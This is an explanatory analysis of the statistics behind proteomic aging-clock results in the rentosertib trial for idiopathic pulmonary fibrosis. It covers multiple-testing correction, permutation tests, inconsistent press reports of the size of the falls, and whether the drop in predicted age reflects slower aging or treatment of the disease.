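The clocks were even trained on many of the same people. ProtAge's 31,808 people and PAC's 37,115 came from a pool of about 53,000, so at least 15,900 must be in both training sets. If the two teams drew their samples independently at random, the number is about 22,000. ProtAge and PAC probably share few proteins, since two random selections of the same sizes would have only about nine in common. ProtAge probably shares many more with OrganAge. The whole-body chronological formula in OrganAge's first version used 77% of the available proteins, so chance alone would give it about 157 of ProtAge's 204.

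Zhavoronkov is the corresponding author of both the rentosertib clock study and the Galkin clock paper. Insilico also holds patents on proteomic aging clocks, so it has a commercial interest in the clocks as well as in the drug.

One *Nature Biotechnology* reviewer wrote that the clocks are not independent, because they share many inputs and predict similar outcomes, and that the correlations among them suggest "substantial redundancy". Zhavoronkov had reported high correlations between most pairs of clocks. Correlations between chronological and mortality clocks were weaker but still positive. He saw this agreement as an advantage over methylation clocks, some of which correlate negatively with each other.

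If six clocks' readings have the same spread and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as steady as the average of 6 ÷ (1 + 5ρ) unrelated readings. That number is six with no correlation and one with perfect correlation. *Associations of proteomic age with mortality and incident chronic diseases* gives some realistic values for ρ. It used five clocks that researchers had trained in other populations, and their age gaps had correlations of between 0.37 and 0.63 even though the clocks had only nine proteins in common. With correlations in that range, six clocks are equivalent to between about 1.4 and 2.1 independent ones.

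These are only rough guides to the rentosertib study. Its clocks have much more in common with each other, which should raise the correlations, but they include both chronological and mortality clocks, which should lower them. Interpreting the trial's results also depends on how changes in the clocks' readings correlate, and the published correspondence doesn't give those figures. In response to the reviewer, the team ran a permutation test, which accounts for the correlations when estimating what chance alone would produce.

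A permutation test can't account for a bias that the clocks share. Suppose older British volunteers often take a blood-pressure drug that raises a certain protein. Every clock trained on those volunteers may then estimate a higher age when that protein is high. If a new drug happens to lower the protein, all of the clocks will give lower ages, and their agreement will be very weak evidence that the patient is biologically younger. The six clocks also used the same blood samples, so a badly handled tube could distort all of their results.

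Zhavoronkov's narrower claim, that comparing clocks guards against spurious signals specific to one of them, is fair. For example, a decision tree in one clock may happen to split at an unlucky level. The team also deserves credit for reporting the clocks that performed badly at baseline. Zhavoronkov said that showing only the ones that met expectations would have been dishonest.

The clocks trained on Chinese volunteers use some of the same Olink measurements but none of the same people, so running them on the trial's protein data would test whether the result depends on UK Biobank. Clocks based on DNA methylation would provide evidence that doesn't depend on protein measurements, but the trial did not collect methylation data, and Zhavoronkov told the reviewers that it is now impossible to get it from the participants.

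## Computing the change in predicted age and testing it

The clock study's main results are changes in predicted age over time, so a clock that overestimates everyone's age by ten years can still be useful. With only 9 or 11 patients in each arm, it is hard to tell a real change from noise.

### The change for a patient and the effect for an arm

For one patient on one clock:

change = predicted age at the visit − predicted age at baseline

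A negative change means that the patient's blood looks younger than it did before treatment.

The effect of the drug is the difference between two averages:

effect = mean change on the drug − mean change on placebo

Here are six invented patients on one clock:

| Patient | Arm | Predicted age, baseline | Predicted age, week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| 2 | Drug | 69 | 68 | −1 |
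| 3 | Drug | 81 | 77 | −4 |
| 4 | Placebo | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 5 | Placebo | 66 | 68 | +2 |
| 6 | Placebo | 78 | 79 | +1 |

The mean change is −3 years on the drug and +1 year on placebo, so the effect is −4 years. If the placebo patients' readings had instead fallen by two years on average, the effect would be −1 year. Readings could fall in both arms if, for example, the laboratory handled the later samples differently. Subtracting the placebo change removes changes that both arms share.

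Researchers can also ignore the placebo arm and test whether patients on the drug changed from their own baseline. Zhavoronkov told the *Nature* referees that the team could use either comparison "depending on the context", but he didn't specify in his replies which one produced the significant results.

The choice matters because a test against baseline is easier to pass than one against placebo. Suppose 11 patients take the drug and their predicted ages fall by 3 years on average. Compared with their own baseline, this fall gives p = 0.04 if the individual changes have a standard deviation of 4.2 years. Compared with 11 placebo patients whose predicted ages don't change on average, reaching the same p-value requires a standard deviation of 3.2 years or less, because the placebo average is uncertain too.

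Testing each arm against its own baseline can also suggest a drug effect where there is little evidence of one. Suppose predicted age falls by 3 years on the drug and by 1 year on placebo, each with a margin of error of 2.8 years. Only the fall on the drug is significant, but the difference between the two falls is 2 years with a margin of error of about 4, which is compatible with no effect.

### Fifty-four comparisons

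The team tested six clocks in three treated arms at three visits after baseline, for a total of 54 comparisons. If the drug did nothing, a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce 2.7 false positives on average. The team therefore limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, to 10% (q < 0.10).

The usual way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.10. With 54 tests, the limit is 0.0019 for the smallest p-value, 0.0037 for the second and 0.039 for the 21st. The result with the largest p-value that is within its limit counts as significant, as do all results with smaller p-values.

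Twenty-one of the 54 comparisons passed. If the team applied this procedure to all 54 at once, each of the 21 had a p-value of 0.039 or less, and about two of them would be expected to be false positives.

Of the 18 comparisons in each arm, nine were significant for 30 mg twice daily, seven for 60 mg once daily and five for 30 mg once daily. The two arms taking 60 mg a day had 16 significant results out of 36, against 5 out of 18 for the lower dose. Zhavoronkov took this as a sign that 60 mg a day has the stronger effect, although he agreed with a referee that the results depended on the regimen and did not simply follow the dose.

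The counts make the ranking of the arms look much more certain than it is. All six clocks use the same samples, so one or two unusual patients can raise or lower an arm's count by several significant results. The team did not report a test of whether nine is significantly more than seven or five. Counting significant results also ignores the size of each effect, so a result that just misses the significance threshold counts the same as one near zero.

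### The permutation test

A *Nature Biotechnology* reviewer asked what results the team would expect if the drug had no effect, given how closely the clocks are correlated. LTBP2, a protein associated with fibrosis, influences all six clocks, according to The Rundown's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026). The 54 comparisons are also linked because the three visits share each patient's baseline and, if the comparisons are with placebo, all of them use the same 9 or 11 placebo patients. If those few patients' predicted ages happened to rise, the drug would look effective on every clock.

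The 10% false discovery rate is an average over imagined repetitions of the study. When tests are correlated, false positives come in clusters, so a single study could have none or a great many.

The team answered with a permutation test. In its standard form, the test works like this:

1. Remove the arm labels from the patients, but keep each patient's readings together, across all clocks and visits.
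2. Deal the labels out again at random, with the same number of patients in each arm.
3. Repeat all 54 comparisons, including the correction for multiple testing, and count the significant results.
4. Do this many times to see which counts chance alone produces.

Keeping each patient's readings together makes the test suitable for correlated clocks. If the readings from two clocks always agree for a patient, they still agree after the shuffle, so false positives cluster in the shuffled data as they would in the real data.

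Zhavoronkov reported a mean of 0.15 significant results per shuffle, against 21 in the real data. That is a large difference, but the mean doesn't show how often chance produces a result as extreme as 21. Two invented sets of shuffles with the same mean show the problem:

| Correlation among the tests | Shuffles with no significant results | Other shuffles | Mean | Shuffles with 21 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
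| Weak | 90% | 5% have one, 5% have two | 0.15 | None |
| Very strong | 99.4% | 0.6% have 25 | 0.15 | 0.6% |

Getting 21 significant results by chance would be practically impossible if the tests were weakly correlated, but would happen about once in 170 shuffles if they were very strongly correlated. Answering the reviewer's question requires the share of shuffles with 21 or more significant results, and the published replies give only the mean.

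Still, the mean limits how large that share can be. If more than about 0.7% of shuffles had produced 21 or more significant results, those shuffles alone would have pushed the mean above 0.15, because 0.0071 × 21 ≈ 0.15. So the p-value for the whole set of results is at most about 0.007, provided the team ran enough shuffles to estimate the mean well. A hundred would not be enough, because in the strongly correlated example they would miss the rare large counts more than half the time.

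This is good evidence that the arms differ by more than chance. It doesn't show which of the 21 results are real, or support the ranking of the arms.

The low mean of 0.15 also suggests that the team tested for a difference from placebo rather than a fall from baseline within each arm. About three quarters of the 42 patients took the drug, so a shuffled arm would still have consisted mostly of treated patients, whose readings had fallen. If the team had tested for a fall from baseline, many of the shuffled tests would have been significant. This reasoning holds only if the team shuffled arm labels. If it shuffled the order of each patient's visits instead, the mean would fit a test against baseline just as well.

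#### What shuffling cannot detect

A permutation test can show whether the arms differ by more than random assignment would explain, but not why they differ. If side effects made frail patients drop out of the treated arms, or if most of the placebo samples were on one faulty plate, the test would correctly detect a difference even if the drug hadn't lowered anyone's predicted age. The test also can't show whether a protein that changes all six clocks' predictions is related to aging.

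The test doesn't account for decisions made after seeing the data either. Researchers who try several thresholds, visits or sets of clocks and keep the best combination would have to repeat the whole search in every shuffle. The team reduced the risk of such selection by including every protein clock it could, but the trial's registered endpoints didn't specify these clocks or a 10% threshold.

### How large the falls were

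The most widely reported result is a fall of 2.71 to 3.46 years at week 4, but reports differ on which arm had it. Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, attributes it to the arm taking 60 mg once daily, on clocks trained on calendar age. The Rundown does the same and specifies four clocks. TechSpot agrees and adds that the two mortality clocks showed no significant change in this arm. Actu Alt Plus' *Rentosertib et âge biologique* (2026), a French fact check, also names 60 mg once daily. Only The Next Web attributes the figures, rounded to 2.7 and 3.5, to the arm taking 30 mg twice daily.

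Four reports contradict one, but the four may have copied from each other. The peer review file provides separate support. Zhavoronkov told the *Nature* referees that the mortality clocks did not detect an effect of 60 mg once daily. The figures in TechSpot match this, with clear falls on the four chronological clocks and no significant change on the other two. The figures are therefore almost certainly for 60 mg once daily.

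A *Nature Biotechnology* reviewer who read an earlier draft wrote that the largest effects occurred at week 4 in the arm taking 30 mg twice daily. The Next Web says this too, so it may have identified the right arm but reported another arm's numbers for it. Both arms took 60 mg a day, which may have added to the confusion.

If the reviewer's description still held in the final version, at least one clock fell by more than 3.46 years in the arm taking 30 mg twice daily. None of these reports gives a full set of figures for that arm. The results by arm look like this:

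| Arm | Significant comparisons, out of 18 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg twice daily | 9 | Broadest agreement among clocks; largest effects in an earlier draft |
| 60 mg once daily | 7 | Falls of 2.71 to 3.46 years on four chronological clocks; no significant change on two mortality clocks |
| 30 mg once daily | 5 | Largest changes on some measures in the draft sent to *Nature*, but the least reliable effect overall |
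| Placebo | Not counted | Little change overall, with increases on some clocks |

If the mortality clocks showed no significant change at weeks 2 and 12 either, all seven significant results for 60 mg once daily came from that dose's 12 comparisons on chronological clocks. The mortality clocks could then account for the entire gap between seven and nine. PAOPAC's abstract doesn't give its training target, but the count of four chronological clocks suggests that PAOPAC estimates calendar age.

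#### A change or an age gap

Actu Alt Plus reads the 2.71 to 3.46 years as an age gap, the amount by which the patients' predicted ages were below their calendar ages at week 4, rather than as a change in predicted age. This reading is very unlikely to be right. Before treatment, the clocks' typical errors ranged from 5.4 to 16.2 years, and at least one clock probably had a large constant offset. Four clocks with such different errors would be very unlikely to all give predicted ages about three years below calendar age, within nine months of each other. They could easily give similar changes, because constant offsets cancel when one predicted age is subtracted from another.

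Öz and The Rundown both describe the figures as reductions, which could mean reductions from baseline or compared with placebo. The two should be similar because the placebo readings changed little, but any rise in those readings would make the reduction compared with placebo larger than the reduction from baseline.

These estimates are too imprecise for the second decimal place to matter. In a comparison of 11 treated and 11 placebo patients, a fall of 3 years with a p-value just under the 0.039 limit would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.8 years. A fall of the same size with a smaller p-value would have a narrower interval. The headline figures also come from the visit with the largest effects, and picking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the true effect.

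#### The company's figure of up to six years

In its summary, Insilico reports that predicted age fell by roughly three to four years, and by up to six on certain clocks. The Next Web notes that six is the top of the range, not its center.

The reports don't name the clock that gave the six-year figure. It may have come from an exploratory model of a single organ, since Öz mentions that some of these gave much larger estimates. It may also have come from a whole-body mortality clock, probably in the arm taking 30 mg twice daily. Öz's comment also suggests that the team ran at least some organ models, perhaps outside the 54 comparisons.

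A six-year fall in predicted age on one clock isn't necessarily a larger effect than a three-year fall on another. Readings vary about three times as much on OrganAge's mortality clock as on its chronological clock, so relative to that variation, a six-year fall on the mortality clock is smaller than a three-year fall on the chronological clock. Öz reports that the researchers did not choose one number as the overall reduction. That was sensible, because an average across these clocks would mix different units.

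### Models of individual proteins

Besides the clocks, the team analyzed the proteins one at a time with linear mixed-effects models. These models use all of a patient's samples together and allow for the fact that samples from the same person resemble each other. A simple version for one treated arm and placebo is:

protein level = b₀ + b₁ × week + b₂ × drug + b₃ × week × drug + patient's offset + error

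The term "drug" is 1 for treated patients and 0 for placebo. The patient's offset, called a random intercept, allows each person's level of the protein to be consistently high or low. b₃, the treatment-by-time interaction, is the important number. If b₁ is +0.01 and b₃ is −0.04, the protein rises by 0.01 NPX units a week on placebo and falls by 0.03 a week on the drug.

According to Öz, 326 proteins changed significantly in treated patients and only two in the placebo group. Actu Alt Plus reports these as 11.5% and 0.07% of the panel. The comparison is not quite fair because there were about three times as many treated patients as placebo patients, and smaller changes can reach significance in a larger group. If the 326 include every protein that changed in any of the three treated arms, each protein also had three chances to show a significant change with the drug. But group size can't be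 the whole explanation, because Zhavoronkov described the protein changes in the arm taking 30 mg once daily as negligible, and that arm was about as large as the placebo arm.

#### Age, sex, body mass index and adverse events

A *Nature* referee objected that the first models did not adjust for age, sex or disease severity. Randomization balances such factors on average, but groups of 9 or 11 can easily end up unbalanced. The team first added calendar age, and the same proteins still changed significantly over time. It later added sex and body mass index to all the mixed-effects models, and the results were qualitatively the same.

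Only 14 proteins were significantly related to calendar age in these patients, and the drug affected just one of them, MXRA8. In the first version of OrganAge, more than 2,000 proteins rose or fell with age in UK Biobank. The difference shows how little a sample of 42 people in a narrow age range can detect, so a factor with no significant effect in this study may still have a real one.

The check on body mass index has the same problem. A reviewer asked whether fixed doses were sufficient for heavier patients, so the team tested whether baseline body mass index correlated with the change in predicted age in 54 combinations. Three had p < 0.05, about as many as expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction (all q > 0.25).

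Zhavoronkov concluded that body mass index had not substantively influenced the changes. But in a group of 11, a correlation has to be at least about 0.6 to reach p < 0.05, and a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about a third of the time. A very strong influence is therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

The reviewer also suspected that adverse events might distort the readings by causing inflammation, and recommended repeating the analysis without patients who had moderate to severe events. The team left out only the six patients with events of grade 3 or higher, so patients with moderate events remained. A new permutation test on the other 36 patients also gave consistent results, so the findings did not depend on those six.

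Disease severity remained unadjusted because the deposited data did not include it, although a baseline FVC reading would have been a rough substitute.

### The fading by week 12

Predicted age had fallen most at week 4 in all three treated arms, but accounts differ on what followed. Öz describes a plateau. The *Nature* referees, who saw an earlier draft, wrote that many clocks moved back toward baseline between weeks 4 and 12. The Star reports that all six clocks still showed a reduction after 12 weeks, while The Rundown notes weaker statistical significance. These accounts are compatible if most readings at week 12 were still below baseline but closer to it than at week 4.

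One *Nature Biotechnology* reviewer asked why the effect would fade, since a drug that changed the biology of aging should have a lasting or growing effect as treatment continues. The reviewer suggested noise at week 4 or dropout as other explanations, but dropout can't be the cause because all 42 patients finished the trial.

#### How noise could produce a peak

Noise is a more serious possibility. Suppose the drug lowers predicted age by two years at every visit. Random error will make each measured effect a little too large or too small, and the largest will usually be an overestimate. If each reading has a random error of 3 years and the two arms have 11 patients each, the largest of the three measured effects will exceed the true effect by about 1.1 years on average. If the largest effect happens to be at week 4, the drug will seem to weaken afterward.

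The peak at week 4 in all three treated arms could be noise. If the team compared each arm with the same placebo patients, an unusually high placebo average at week 4 would create the peak in all three at once. The agreement among clocks doesn't rule this out, because they all used the same blood samples.

Noise of this kind could explain why the effect seemed to peak, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the permutation test makes it unlikely that chance alone produced 21 significant comparisons. A modest, steady effect that noise exaggerated at week 4 would fit both the permutation test and the fading.

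#### Time as a set of categories

Another reviewer pointed out that the mixed-effects models assumed a straight-line change over time, although the effect seemed to rise and then fade. Suppose a protein's level is 0.4 NPX units below baseline at week 2, 0.6 below at week 4 and 0.3 below at week 12. A straight line fitted to the baseline and these three points falls by only 0.14 units over the 12 weeks. A model testing for a steady trend could miss this protein, even though its level had fallen by about a third at week 4.

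The team added an analysis that treats each visit as a separate category. The model estimates one difference from baseline for each visit instead of a single slope, so it can fit any pattern across visits. However, each estimate relies on less data.

By this analysis, only 5–9% of the protein shifts were transient, meaning they were significant at an earlier visit but not at week 12. The others lasted or appeared only later. Zhavoronkov concluded that the drug's effects on proteins are largely durable and may only appear to fade because of how the clocks are built. The clocks were trained on differences that accumulate over decades, so they may respond differently to a brief change caused by a drug.

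The persistent protein changes are useful evidence that the drug was still having an effect at week 12. The explanation about the clocks is less convincing. A clock applies the same formula to every sample, so identical protein levels always give the same predicted age. If the predicted age rose between weeks 4 and 12, some protein levels must have changed, and this could happen in at least three ways even though few shifts were transient.

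First, a few proteins can account for much of the change in predicted age. For example, 20 proteins might together lower predicted age by 3 years at week 4, with 19 contributing 0.1 years each and one contributing 1.1. If only that one returns to baseline by week 12, just 5% of the protein shifts were transient, but more than a third of the fall in predicted age is gone.

Many proteins could also have moved partway back. A shift that shrinks by half still counts as lasting if it is significant at week 12. Some shifts that appeared only later may also have raised predicted age, canceling part of the earlier fall. The team identified the proteins that contributed most to the change in predicted age between weeks 4 and 12, which is the right way to distinguish these possibilities.

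Zhavoronkov may still be right that the rise after week 4 has little to do with aging. The clocks' weights are based on differences among untreated volunteers, and a protein level that a drug has changed may not indicate age in the same way. But this argument applies equally to the fall before week 4, so it gives no obvious reason to trust the fall more than the rise.

#### Adaptation and stress

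The fading could also be a real response to the drug, since the body may adapt to continued treatment. The team acknowledged to the *Nature* referees that taking the drug for longer might have adverse effects, and proposed studying intermittent doses. Zhavoronkov cited TRIIM, a trial that tried to rejuvenate the thymus, an immune organ, as a precedent for the pattern. A *Nature Biotechnology* reviewer objected that TRIIM was very different, because its participants were healthy men, and that it had also been criticized.

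Another reviewer asked for signs of cellular stress or exhaustion at week 12. The team used gene set enrichment analysis, which tests whether the proteins in a biological pathway tend to rise or fall together. The panel covered only one relevant pathway well enough, the cell's response to chemical stress. The proteins in this pathway tended to rise by week 12 in the arm taking 30 mg twice daily (q = 0.019), but did not change significantly in the arm taking 60 mg once daily.

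Zhavoronkov called these results inconclusive and left them out of the paper's main text. One pathway in one arm is weak evidence, but the increase deserves a follow-up because it occurred in the arm with the most significant clock results, and 0.019 is well below the 0.10 threshold that the team used for the clocks.

More frequent blood samples would help distinguish between these explanations. Two or three baseline samples per patient would reduce the noise in every change from baseline, and samples at weeks 6, 8 and 10 would show whether week 4 was a real peak. The phase 3 trial is expected to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to TechSpot. Its main purpose is to measure lung function, but stored blood from several visits would also show whether predicted age stays down during a year of treatment.

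## Telling slower aging from a treated lung

Even if rentosertib really lowered predicted age, it may not have slowed aging. IPF brings chronic inflammation, disturbed metabolism and cellular stress, which all change blood proteins in ways that raise the age that clocks predict. A drug that relieves the disease should therefore lower predicted age whether or not it affects aging. A *Nature Biotechnology* reviewer called this the central problem with the study and judged the findings "entirely consistent with pure disease modification".

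Modest relief of the disease could account for the reported fall in predicted age. Suppose a clock gives a healthy 67-year-old a predicted age of 67 and adds ten years for IPF. If a drug undoes 30% of the protein changes that IPF causes, the patient's predicted age falls from 77 to 74, even though the patient is aging as fast as before. That is about the fall reported at week 4 for 60 mg once daily.

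Four weeks is also long enough for disease-related proteins to change. *Inhaled LTI-03 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes a 14-day trial of another experimental drug in 24 patients. Both doses lowered interleukin-11, a protein that activates fibroblasts, in samples brushed from deep in the airways, and the higher dose also lowered the collagen component COL1A1. Each group had at most nine patients, and the samples came from airways rather than blood, but the trial suggests that such proteins can respond within two weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that 12 weeks of a third drug, bexotegrast, reduced the collagen signal on lung scans by 20%.

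A *Nature* referee raised the same objection and was most concerned about the Galkin clock, which its makers designed around fibrosis. The referee suspected that the clocks rely on established IPF markers such as COL1A1 and MMP7. The referee suggested testing whether the clocks' main proteins track IPF severity, or trying the clocks on people with another age-related lung disease. Zhavoronkov offered other analyses instead and said suitable data on other lung diseases and antifibrotic drugs were rare. The closest studies his team found had examined pirfenidone with a different technology, tested nintedanib in stomach cancer cells, or measured far fewer proteins.

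Data on an approved antifibrotic such as nintedanib would be especially useful. If nintedanib lowered predicted age as much as rentosertib did, rentosertib's effect would probably come from treating IPF rather than from blocking TNIK specifically.

Testing the drug in people without IPF would rule out treatment of the disease as the reason for a drop in predicted age. Ren and colleagues gave rentosertib to healthy participants in a 78-person phase 1 safety trial. If the investigators kept suitable blood samples, they could run the clocks on them, although phase 1 trials often last only days or weeks. A drop in healthy people still wouldn't prove that the drug slows aging, because Ren and colleagues also found that it reduces inflammation. It could lower predicted age in the way that recovery from an infection might.

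Some researchers consider IPF a form of accelerated aging, which would make it harder to distinguish treating the disease from slowing aging. Galkin and colleagues use "accelerated aging" in their title, although they concluded that IPF does more than speed up aging. Either way, a drug could slow aging in the lungs without affecting the rest of the body, so a fall in a whole-body clock's reading would not show that the whole body was aging more slowly.

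### The regression on lung function

Zhavoronkov's team first tried to separate the two effects by using forced vital capacity (FVC). If predicted age fell only because the lungs improved, patients with larger gains in FVC should have had larger falls in predicted age. A simple regression tests this:

change in predicted age = a + b × change in FVC + error

R², the share of the variation in predicted-age changes that the regression explains, is the square of the correlation between the two changes. Zhavoronkov reported only a weak correlation and concluded that patients' improved health did not fully explain what he called the anti-aging effect.

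The result is evidence against the simple explanation that the clocks act as an indirect breathing test. But a reviewer pointed out that FVC is an incomplete measure of illness. A patient's FVC could stay the same while inflammation subsides or metabolism improves, and either change could lower predicted age.

A correlation also can't show what caused the average fall in predicted age. Suppose a drug relieves inflammation equally in four patients, and each one's predicted age falls by three years. Their FVC changes by −100, 0, +100 and +200 mL, mostly because some blow harder than others during the test. The changes in FVC don't correlate with the fall in predicted age, because that fall is the same in every patient, yet treating the disease caused all of it.

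Measurement error weakens the correlation further. For independent errors:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one change × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation that isn't due to measurement error. If it is 50% for both changes, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4, and R² will be 16% instead of 64%. Even a perfect correlation would give an R² of only 25%. The reliabilities in this trial are unknown, but FVC readings are noisy and each patient had only one baseline protein sample.

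With 42 patients, the correlation is also uncertain. A measured correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.6.

The team had no FVC readings from week 4, so it could not check whether the patients whose lungs had improved by then were the ones whose predicted age had fallen.

MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results* reports that falls in COL1A1, MMP10 and FAP, three proteins that promote scarring, correlated with improvements in FVC in the high-dose group. If the clocks' readings correlated less well with FVC than these proteins did, the clocks were probably also detecting something else. That could be aging, but it could also be inflammation or another part of the disease that FVC doesn't measure.

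A strong correlation would also not have proved that the drug only treats the disease, because a drug that slowed aging throughout the body might improve the lungs most in the patients who responded best. The regression therefore provides little evidence about which explanation is right.

### The mismatch between the two 60 mg regimens

FVC rose most in patients taking 60 mg once daily, while the clocks showed the most consistent effect in those taking 30 mg twice daily. At first, the team used this mismatch as evidence that the drug affects aging separately from fibrosis. If the clocks were only detecting healthier lungs, the group with the largest lung benefit should also have had the clearest fall in predicted age.

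This argument depends on both rankings being right, and both are uncertain. The 60 mg once-daily arm gained an average of 98.4 mL, with a margin of error of about 88 mL. If the result for 30 mg twice daily was about as precise, the difference between the two arms has a margin of roughly 120 mL. That difference would be statistically reliable only if the twice-daily arm had lost more than about 20 mL. The clock ranking is based on nine significant comparisons in one arm and seven in the other, and it covers only part of each arm. A reviewer wrote that the mismatch "could equally reflect noise in an underpowered study".

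Zhavoronkov also pointed to a difference in the kinds of proteins that changed. The team used STRING, a database of known and predicted links between proteins, to cluster the affected proteins. In both arms, the largest clusters involved immunity and the material between cells, as expected for a drug that treats fibrosis. Only the twice-daily arm had clusters involved in metabolism, including the processing of cholesterol and of glutathione, a molecule that protects cells from chemical damage.

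This is a more specific clue than a count of significant results, but it doesn't rule out disease treatment, because IPF disturbs metabolism too. The absence of a cluster in the other arm is also weak evidence. If five linked proteins narrowly pass the significance threshold in one arm and narrowly miss it in the other, only one arm shows a cluster, even though the drug's effects are nearly the same. A direct test would compare the changes in these proteins between the two arms.

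#### Peak drug levels

The team attributes the mismatch to the higher peak in blood concentration after a single 60 mg dose. In an early draft, they suggested that taking 30 mg twice daily keeps levels steadier and avoids surges that make the drug act on unintended targets. In the revised paper, they propose that the higher peaks may block, and even saturate, a different set of kinases.

The basic idea is sound. In a simple model, the share of an enzyme that a drug blocks is

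share blocked = C ÷ (C + C₅₀)

where C is the drug's concentration and C₅₀ is the concentration that blocks half of the enzyme. For TNIK, C₅₀ was 31 nanomolar in enzyme tests. Suppose that the peak is 100 nanomolar after 30 mg and 250 after 60 mg, and that some other kinase has a C₅₀ of 500:

| | Peak of 100 nanomolar | Peak of 250 nanomolar |
|---|---|---|
| TNIK blocked | 76% | 89% |
| Other kinase blocked | 17% | 33% |

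The higher peak blocks only a little more TNIK but about twice as much of the other kinase. If blocking the other kinase helped the lungs but raised some of the proteins that increase a mortality clock's reading, the results would look much like those of the trial. A side effect could have a similar result if, for example, high peaks injured liver cells and the proteins leaking out of them raised the clock's reading while FVC improved.

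But peak levels alone can't explain the results. Patients taking 30 mg once daily had about the same peaks as those taking 30 mg twice daily, yet their arm had the weakest clock results. The explanation therefore needs a second condition, that the total daily dose must be high enough. The three regimens differ in just these two ways:

| Regimen | Peak level | Total daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg once daily | Lower | 30 mg |
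| 30 mg twice daily | Lower | 60 mg |
| 60 mg once daily | Higher | 60 mg |

An explanation that can draw on both peak and total dose would fit almost any ranking of the three arms. If 60 mg once daily had given the best clock results, the team could have said that high peaks were necessary. If 30 mg once daily had given the best results, the team could have said that high peaks and high total doses were both harmful.

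A reviewer called the explanation plausible but "entirely post-hoc", and argued that the team should have predicted from what it knew about TNIK that dosing frequency would matter. Zhavoronkov accepted this, labeled the hypothesis post hoc in the revised paper and acknowledged that the pattern could be spurious.

Another reviewer had asked for the drug concentrations of the patients in the clock study. The team instead cited average levels from earlier trial reports. Individual levels would better test whether high peaks interfere with the clock effect, because patients on the same dose absorb and break down a drug at different rates. If high peaks do interfere, the patients in each arm with unusually high peaks should have smaller falls in predicted age.

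### Protein trends in UK Biobank

The team next tested whether rentosertib shifts proteins in the opposite direction from normal aging, using 55,319 profiles from UK Biobank as the reference. This comparison did not use FVC or the clocks' formulas.

The calculation needs two numbers for every protein. One is its aging slope, the average change in its level for each additional year of age among UK Biobank volunteers. The other is its change over time in patients taking the drug. The team then checked whether the two numbers tend to have opposite signs. Here is an invented example with five proteins, in NPX:

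| Protein | Change per decade of age | Change on the drug | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | −0.10 | Against aging |
| B | +0.10 | −0.05 | Against aging |
| C | −0.10 | +0.05 | Against aging |
| D | +0.15 | +0.10 | With aging |
| E | −0.05 | −0.10 | With aging |

Three of the five proteins change in the opposite direction from aging, but the correlation between the two columns is only −0.09. A perfect reversal, in which every protein changed in the opposite direction from its aging slope and in exact proportion to it, would give −1.

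In the trial, the correlation was statistically significant for 30 mg twice daily, but Zhavoronkov described it as weak. Even a tiny correlation can be significant across thousands of proteins. If the analysis used all 2,841 proteins and treated them as independent, a correlation of 0.04 would give p < 0.05 while accounting for less than 0.2% of the variation in the proteins' responses to the drug.

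Protein levels aren't independent, however. If one patient's inflammation subsides, dozens of them may fall together. The twice-daily arm had no more than 11 patients, so a few people could produce a pattern across hundreds of proteins. A fairer test would shuffle the patients among the arms, as the team did for the clocks, and recalculate the correlation each time. The published replies don't mention such a test for this comparison.

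The comparison also isn't independent of the clocks. Galkin and colleagues trained their clock on 55,319 UK Biobank profiles, almost certainly the same ones used in the comparison. A chronological clock uses the way proteins vary with age, and the comparison uses the aging slopes of the same proteins, so a drug that lowers such a clock's reading will tend to move proteins against their aging slopes. Zhavoronkov called the comparison non-circular because it doesn't rely on the proteins selected for the clocks. That is true of the method, but the result still repeats much of what the clocks had already shown.

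Disease complicates this comparison too. Older volunteers are sicker on average, so some of the aging slopes reflect illness. If IPF raises the same inflammatory proteins as age does, treating IPF will lower them and appear to oppose aging. The revised paper keeps the comparison as correlational evidence and acknowledges the problem of comparing generally healthy volunteers with people who have IPF.

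Proteins that IPF and aging change in opposite directions would give a better test. If a protein rises with age but falls in IPF, a drug that only treats the disease should raise it toward its normal level, which would look like aging. A drug that only slows aging should lower the protein or keep it from rising. The gene lists that Galkin and colleagues generated suggest some candidates, but researchers would first have to confirm them by measuring the proteins in blood from IPF patients and healthy people of the same age.

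### Senescence-related proteins

The team also looked for a fall in proteins linked to senescence. The University of Minnesota's *The human body's aging clock keeps its own time* distinguishes senolytic drugs, which remove senescent cells, from senomorphic drugs, which reduce the harmful effects of what those cells release. Tang and colleagues had found in cell cultures that rentosertib behaves like a senomorphic drug, so the team had reason to look for a similar effect in patients.

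#### How gene set enrichment analysis works

Single proteins are noisy, and a drug might lower many of them slightly without a significant change in any one. Gene set enrichment analysis can still detect such a shift. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Rank all the measured proteins from the largest rise to the largest fall.
2. Go down the ranking with a running score that starts at zero. Add a fixed amount for each protein on the list and subtract a fixed amount for each protein that isn't, with the amounts chosen so that the score ends at zero.
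3. Record the score's greatest distance from zero, with its sign. This is the enrichment score.
4. Compare it with scores from shuffled data to see how often chance gives one as extreme.

Suppose three of ten proteins are on the senescence list. Each listed protein adds 1/3 to the score, and each of the others subtracts 1/7. If the listed proteins rank 7th, 9th and 10th, the score drops to −6/7, or about −0.86, before rising. That strongly negative score means the listed proteins are concentrated among those that fell. If they rank 2nd, 5th and 9th, the score stays within 0.24 of zero.

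Common versions of the method give more weight to proteins with larger changes. They also adjust for the size of the list, so that users can compare long and short lists.

#### A list from bone tissue

The analysis showed a decline in senescence markers, but it relied heavily on a list called SenMayo. A *Nature* referee objected that SenMayo came from RNA in bone biopsies and that nobody had validated it for proteins in serum. RNA from one tissue is an imperfect guide to protein levels in blood, which is also a problem for the organ clocks.

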